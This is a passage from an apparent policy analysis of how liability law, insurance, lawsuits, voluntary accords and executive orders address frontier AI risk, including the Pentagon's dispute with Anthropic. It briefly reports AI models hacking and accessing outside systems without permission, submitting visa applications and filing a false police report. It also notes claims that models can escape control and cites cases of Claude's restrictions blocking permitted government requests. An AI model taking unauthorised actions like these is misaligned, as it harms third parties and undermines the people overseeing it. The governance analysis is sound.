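A developer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing under negligence law. This would be a serious gap if, as the UN panel fears, incidents like OpenAI's can have causes other than carelessness.

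### Liability without fault

Product liability law can help victims because they need only prove that a product was defective and caused harm. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed over a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the question. Florida's suit against OpenAI also includes product liability claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

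The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

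The directive still excludes many claims. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data they did not use professionally. A patient injured because a hospital was hacked could therefore sue, but the hospital's supplier could not. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which could help companies whose models nobody fully understands. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make other lawsuits over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

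The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This comes much closer to covering the Hugging Face case than ordinary product liability does. If the final text requires no proof of fault, a company in Hugging Face's position would only have to show that the model caused the damage. The rule would do less about misuse, because a model that hacks a bank on a criminal's instructions is doing what its user intended.

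Private lawsuits can cost more than fines. A federal judge gave final approval in July to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly pirated, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But copyright law sets a minimum sum for each infringed work, so the authors did not have to prove what the copying had cost them, whereas victims of an AI accident would have to prove their losses.

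### Damages too large to pay

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion. If a company worth that much caused a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, its owners would bear at most 3.2% of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them little reason to prevent it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy. When a smaller accident could have been a catastrophe, courts would charge the company for that risk too. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 break-ins like the supplier's cost $20 million and the last one costs $1 trillion. The expected harm of each is about $1.02 billion, so a developer that pays only the supplier's losses pays about 2% of it. Weil would have courts add punitive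 damages to cover the rest. However, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would limit the total to $200 million, about a fifth of the expected harm. Juries would also have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe, on which experts disagree sharply.

Weil also favours compulsory insurance. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would inspect developers and charge careless ones more, and a developer that could not get cover could not operate. None of the frontier AI laws in force requires such insurance. The closest precedent is nuclear power. Since 1957 American reactor operators have had to carry insurance, now $500 million per site, and after a serious accident they must all contribute to a common fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at roughly that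 amount. A similar scheme for AI would have only a handful of frontier developers to share the cost, compared with more than 90 reactors.

Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several of them, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from their policies. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry can underwrite. Compulsory insurance would therefore work better for smaller losses, such as those from a hacked supplier, than for a pandemic. A government could cover the largest losses, but the public would then bear that risk again.

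### The suit to halt frontier development

Payment cannot undo a death, so some plaintiffs want courts to act before harm occurs. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They ask a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models.

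The nonprofits rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as the state. According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful: building AI that improves itself, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that these practices are a public nuisance.

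Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". Such remarks make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but they don't show that any particular model is unsafe. If courts hold these remarks against the speakers, executives will probably talk less openly about risk. The complaint also lists recent incidents, which are stronger evidence: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

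The plaintiffs must first show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That argument has a real chance, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

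Winning the order the plaintiffs want looks much harder. Two of the five practices, self-improvement and the pursuit of superintelligence, are not clearly illegal under any existing statute, and California judges can decline to issue orders that would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy. A judge who thought the companies had acted unfairly might prefer a narrower order, such as one requiring them to keep agents in secure test environments. Even an order to halt completely would bind only the five companies and leave Chinese developers free to continue.

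No court appears to have ruled on the case as of early December 2026. Some of the same companies face the opposite accusation in a separate suit, which alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development.

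## Voluntary agreements between governments and developers

A government that wants developers to act within weeks can ask them for voluntary commitments. Lawsuits take years, and Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier models. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments in 2023, and the Trump administration did so in 2026. The two administrations could not enforce these commitments directly, but they did not need a vote in Congress to get them.

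### Why governments ask and companies agree

Voluntary agreements appeal to governments mainly because they can be reached quickly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, and 70 days later President Trump and six companies signed an accord on safety controls. An agreement can also cover things that no agency has the power to regulate. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal.

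A public promise may help a company reassure customers and investors after an accident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed the accord, and that its leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company may also hope that a promise will persuade lawmakers that there is less need for a statute.

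The government is also a large customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Later that year Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and others agreed to work with the administration on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. Anthropic's troubles with the Pentagon in February and the Commerce Department in June showed how much bad relations with the administration can hurt a developer.

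A shared promise can also ease the competitive pressure to cut safety checks. A developer that spends an extra month on checks loses a month to its rivals, unless they do the same. But each company would still gain by secretly skipping the checks, so the agreement is fragile unless companies can see what the others are doing. It also carries a legal risk, because competition law has no general exemption for agreements that a president encourages. Four of the accord's six signatories are already defending the suit that accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

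### The commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises:

- test models before release, partly with independent experts
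- share information about risks with other companies and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- develop ways to show users that content is AI-generated
- report publicly on models' abilities and limits
- give priority to research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

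The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Without that change, a company behind the frontier might never have had a model its promises covered.

Wang and colleagues checked how well the companies had kept these promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

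The 16 companies scored 54% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. Together, the companies earned about 8 of the 48 available points. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 accord.

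The score is best read as a measure of what the public could verify, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for measures that a company kept private. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and several signatories hardly develop models. The score also does not measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, since a company earned the same point for something it would have done anyway.

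### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Trump prefers the term, and an executive order he signed the same day makes it official, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

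Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, the AI division of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not this time. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

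1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
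4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The accord suggests that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense, but commits the companies to them either way. The wording about hacking follows a series of incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

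The accord does not specify who may carry out the outside assessments, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls. The criticism is fair, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules.

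The auditor only has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", so weak controls could pass, as in any compliance audit. The auditor reports to the board committee, whose independence may be fragile at a company with a controlling shareholder. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

A committee could still be useful. Basu notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If directors had received such warnings themselves, they might have acted on them.

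### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is responsible for following up on the accord. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

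The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and then had 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Stan reported that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord. Michael is responsible for a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

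The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told all AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". But they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, and the Force appears to have no legal power to punish a company that reports late.

The accord set no dates, but on December 3 the White House published dates it had agreed with the six companies. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

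| Promise in the accord | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| Internal safety team | December 31, 2026 | Whether it can stop a release |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the work must finish |
| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company learns its findings |

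The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for those auditors to check. This could be useful if the auditors expose gaps early, but an auditor who helps write the standards will find it harder to judge them independently.

A company that misses one of these dates does not break the law or owe a fine. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". But the dates are public, so journalists can ask each company on January 1 who its auditor is, and a company without one will be embarrassed.

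The administration could also punish a company by using export controls against it, as it did to Anthropic in June, or by buying less from it. These threats give companies a reason to comply with the accord. They also make enforcement unpredictable, because officials could punish one company for missing a deadline and overlook the same lapse at a friendly one.

### The Paris Call

France led a separate effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on November 9, 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The document has no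 deadlines or common limits on risk.

The alerts could be useful because a flaw in one company's model may also exist in another's. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that a model needs no outside testing. The White House accord has been easier to check since December 3, at least for its first steps.

### What makes a promise hold

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, publicly verifiable, and suited to each company's business. In 2023, companies committed to "investing in cybersecurity", which almost any spending would satisfy. By contrast, anyone can check whether a company hired an auditor by December 31. The researchers also suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after signing. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027, but the published deadlines do not include such a report.

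Consumer law can give some promises legal force. US law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, including about safety. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then fine the company for violating it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and the company accepted an order. In 2019, eight years after the accusation, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

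This only works if a statement is definite enough to be false. It could well be deceptive for a developer to announce that an independent auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had seen only a small part of them. A developer that openly admits missing a deadline deceives nobody, and a claim to take safety seriously is probably too vague to enforce. Ferguson's position is also awkward, because he would have to police promises he helps to oversee as a leader of the Force. State attorneys general can act without him, as California did when it accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

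Experience in other industries suggests that promises need some outside pressure. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry created after the Bhopal disaster. The programme then had no real penalties, and its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies did. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them closely, and less likely to if they had poor records. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary agreements will work best on companies with good records, which need them least.

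### Do agreements delay legislation?

Officials prefer agreements partly because they are quick. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also argued that models' complexity makes them very hard for outsiders to examine, though the accord relies on outsiders to assess the companies' controls.

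The accord may produce results sooner than a law would. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have hired outside auditors at least a year before Illinois requires audits in 2028. But the accord sets no date for finishing an audit.

Critics worry that such agreements reduce the pressure for binding rules. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, says the risks can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had already said in May that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026). Some in the industry agree that promises are not enough. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

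The evidence that agreements delay laws is weak. When Biden announced the 2023 commitments, he also promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order came three months later, but Congress never passed a law on frontier models. Congress might well have failed to agree even without the commitments, and House Speaker Mike Johnson still called consensus "elusive" after the 2026 accord. Lawmakers have kept proposing bills since then, including the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, and both Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord only a start. Opponents of these bills can now argue that the companies have already taken responsibility. But if the four layers work, Congress could require them of every frontier developer, and the six signatories would find it hard to object.

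## What executive orders can do

The White House accord depends on companies' goodwill. A president who wants more than that without waiting for Congress can sign an executive order. The order needs no vote or public comment, but it can only tell agencies to use powers they already have. If the president tells the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers, the department needs a statute that lets it require them. A developer that objects can sue, and a court will block the requirement if no statute supports it.

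Many orders therefore change little on the day they are signed. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) that the December 2025 order against state AI laws would have no effect of its own until agencies acted on it.

### The steel case and a ban on unapproved models

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman cited no particular statute, only the general powers of the president and commander in chief. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the seizure was illegal. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion contains the test that courts now use:

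1. If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its strongest.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on the Constitution alone, and the outcome is uncertain. Jackson thought it would depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. If the action conflicts with what Congress has decided, the president's power is at its weakest, and the president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

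Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set up other procedures for dealing with strikes and in 1947 had rejected a power to seize plants.

Suppose a president now orders that no developer may release a frontier model without the Commerce Secretary's approval. The government's lawyers would look for a statute that puts the order in the first category. Their best candidate is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. They could argue that deciding who may use a model with strong hacking abilities is a kind of allocation. But presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also sceptical when the government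 claims to find a vast new power in ambiguous wording.

Without a statute, the order would fall into the second or third category. Congress has considered requiring approval before release, for example in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but has not voted the idea down. The developer would therefore have weaker evidence of Congress's wishes than the steel companies had. The president would still need some constitutional power over a private product on the domestic market, which Truman lacked. If the order stopped developers from publishing weights or code, they could also argue that it restricted their freedom of speech. A general ban would probably fail, but an order that halted one model for a few days during an attack would have a better chance, because Jackson gave weight to events.

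### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Neil Chilson, a critic of the order who testified at a House hearing, counted 136 requirements in it, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Most of them told agencies to write guidelines, run pilot projects or study a problem. Section 4.2 reached companies directly. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The reports had to cover:

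- training plans and the security of the training process
- who held the model's weights and how they protected them
- the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in

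10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of capacity, so a month is more realistic. The cluster reports would have told officials who was able to train a covered model before anyone had started.

The order cited the Defense Production Act as its authority, but used a milder part of it than the allocation power. Title VII lets the president demand information needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The department sent a compulsory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, just within its deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have had to disclose any covered training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and answer the department's questions within 30 days. A company with nothing new to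 report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

Neither the order nor the proposed rule let the department stop a training run or a release. If a company had reported that its model could help make a pathogen, officials would have needed some other authority to act.

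The department justified the rule by noting that manufacturers were already building AI into military aircraft, spy satellites and cyberdefence software, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. Critics thought this stretched the act too far. According to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), Senator Mike Rounds said there was no national emergency over AI, though the power to collect information does not depend on one. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the act defines national defence narrowly and that earlier presidents had used it for tangible shortages. Chilson objected that the order let the government watch a whole industry for risks unrelated to production.

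No court appears to have ruled on these objections. The survey was probably lawful, because the act expressly mentions industry studies and the department has long run them. A permanent duty to report safety tests would have been harder to defend, because officials learn little about the supply of military goods from testing whether a chatbot will help terrorists.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had not finished its rule, so the reporting duty ended with the order. Three days later Trump signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. A finished rule would have lasted longer, because the department would normally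 have had to invite public comment before repealing it. But the new administration could have stopped enforcing it immediately.

CAISI and its testing agreements survived, as did NIST's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which California and New York adopted. None of these needed a presidential order to continue.

### The orders of June and September 2026

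Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, is much gentler on developers. Its firmest instructions are for the government itself. According to the text published by the White House, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian agencies' computers. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, which AI companies can choose to join, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a crime.

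Trump's executive order invites developers to give officials access to their models for testing, with no penalty for declining. Representative Don Beyer complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Biden's order was tougher on paper, since a company that ignored the 2024 survey risked a penalty. But it could get officials only documents, while a developer that accepts Trump's invitation gives them the model itself.

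Developers may find it harder over time to decline the invitation to government testing. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned clients that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become the expected standard of care. If a model injured people and its developer was the only large one to have refused testing, the victims' lawyers would cite that refusal in a negligence case.

Trump's order of September 29, 2026, mainly changes terminology. It tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that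 people have set. The new federal term therefore includes systems as simple as spam filters. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition for Congress to adopt.

Even this simple instruction has had mixed results. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that most officials complied, but that a State Department page on "Super Intelligence" also used "AI" four times. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would too. Trump has no power over California's agencies or Congress. If Congress adopted the order's definition, a ban on "superintelligence" such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed could cover nearly all AI, unless the bill defined the term itself.

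### Powers an administration already holds

Presidents can influence developers more strongly than these two orders suggest, because Congress has passed many broad economic and security laws. None of the laws in the table was written for frontier AI.

| Power | Main statute | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Federal Property and Administrative Services Act (1949) | Set conditions for selling to agencies | A company can decline to sell |
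| Supply-chain exclusion | 10 U.S.C. § 3252; Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) | Keep a supplier out of sensitive government systems | Does not cover ordinary customers |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Require a licence to send chips or technology abroad or share them with foreigners | Does not cover Americans' use at home |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
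| Production orders | Defense Production Act (1950) | Put government orders first and require companies to accept them | Courts have hardly tested the broader powers |

**Purchasing terms.** In July 2025 Trump signed an order against federal use of AI models with ideological biases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that all its AI contracts must include a clause allowing "any lawful use."

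Courts have given presidents a fair amount of freedom to set conditions for federal contractors. In 1978 President Carter set voluntary limits on wage and price increases and barred companies that ignored them from large government contracts. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the policy in 1979, because lower prices would save the government money. But several appeals courts blocked President Biden's 2021 order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, which they found too remote from economical purchasing. Requiring developers to let the government test any model they sell to it would be much closer to ordinary purchasing, since a buyer has an obvious interest in whether a product is safe. A president could therefore probably make testing compulsory for most leading developers without a new law.

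**Export controls.** In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Four months later the administration allowed the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, this time for 25%. American AI developers also depend on export licences. OpenAI, for example, needs them to put advanced chips in the data centres it plans to build with partners in the United Arab Emirates.

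Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and court review. The department can therefore act by letter, without public comment, and companies have few grounds to sue. No court appears to have ruled on the chip controls.

The president can use **emergency economic powers** only after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden's 2023 order used an emergency over foreign hackers, first declared in 2015, as the basis for a proposed rule on cloud companies' foreign customers.

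The courts have limited the president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, partly because the act exempts "informational materials". A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, ruling that the act did not authorise them. A president could probably still use the act to stop American companies from paying a Chinese developer, but the act provides little basis for controlling what an American developer releases to Americans.

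**Production orders.** Congress had last extended the Defense Production Act through September 2026. In October the administration was still using its funds for energy projects, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a law for mobilising industry in wartime into a general tool for intervening in the economy. No president has yet used the Act to force an AI developer to supply a model, but Hegseth threatened to do so in February.

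### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The threat came out of a dispute over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which barred the use of Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

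Rozenshtein thinks that whether the act allows this depends on exactly what the government wants. The government routinely jumps the queue for products that a company already sells. It could arguably demand Claude without the contractual limits, because the model would be the same and only the terms would change. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to justify, since it would amount to ordering a new product. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. But defying an order under the act can be a crime, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a court for emergency relief.

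Anthropic refused, and the government chose to label it a supply-chain risk. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic under both supply-chain statutes in the table. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which have issued conflicting rulings.

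In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no fair hearing first, and had misapplied section 3252. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had just proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards, and were discussing work with its Mythos model. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

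On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

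The two courts read the technical evidence differently. The appeals judges stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin described one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin found that the two disputed limits on the version made for national security users existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

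Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words indicate different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December 2026, the full court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case.

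This dispute was about removing limits on a model's use. A power to override a developer's decisions can weaken safeguards as easily as strengthen them, depending on who holds office.

### Why a request is hard to refuse

The administration can change what a company does without winning in court. Anthropic says the Pentagon's label has cost it billions of dollars in business, Reuters reported, and other developers can see that they could face similar losses. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, an article on the German news site heise online, describes developers under the June order as "voluntold".

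Take the earlier example of a model that would raise OpenAI's 2025 revenue by 10%. A delay of 13 days, like the one for GPT-5.6, would cost about $46 million. If a hostile government could cost the company $2 billion, refusing makes financial sense only if the chance of retaliation is below

$46 million ÷ $2 billion ≈ 2.3%.

Only the revenue and the length of the delay are real figures, but the result does not depend much on the exact numbers. After what happened to Anthropic in February and June, few executives would put the chance of retaliation that low. A request to give up a product permanently would be different because the company would lose far more by agreeing.

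The law offers some protection against such pressure, since the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not threaten private companies to suppress speech they dislike. But a developer that delays a model under pressure may struggle to show that the delay suppressed anyone's speech, and it would also have to prove the threat. A private phone call leaves much less evidence than Anthropic had in the posts where Trump and Hegseth explained what they were doing and why.

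### Speed, durability and accountability

Executive action is fast. The Commerce Department surveyed developers 88 days after Biden's order, and in June 2026 it took Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter. But in Illinois, which passed its audit requirement in July 2026, audits will not start until 2028.

Executive action often doesn't last. Biden's reporting scheme ended before the permanent rule was ready, the H20 restriction lasted about four months, and the export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. That helps when officials have made a mistake. But a developer plans its models a year or more ahead and will not invest much in meeting a requirement that may soon be gone. An agency also can't easily recruit specialists for a programme that the next president may cancel.

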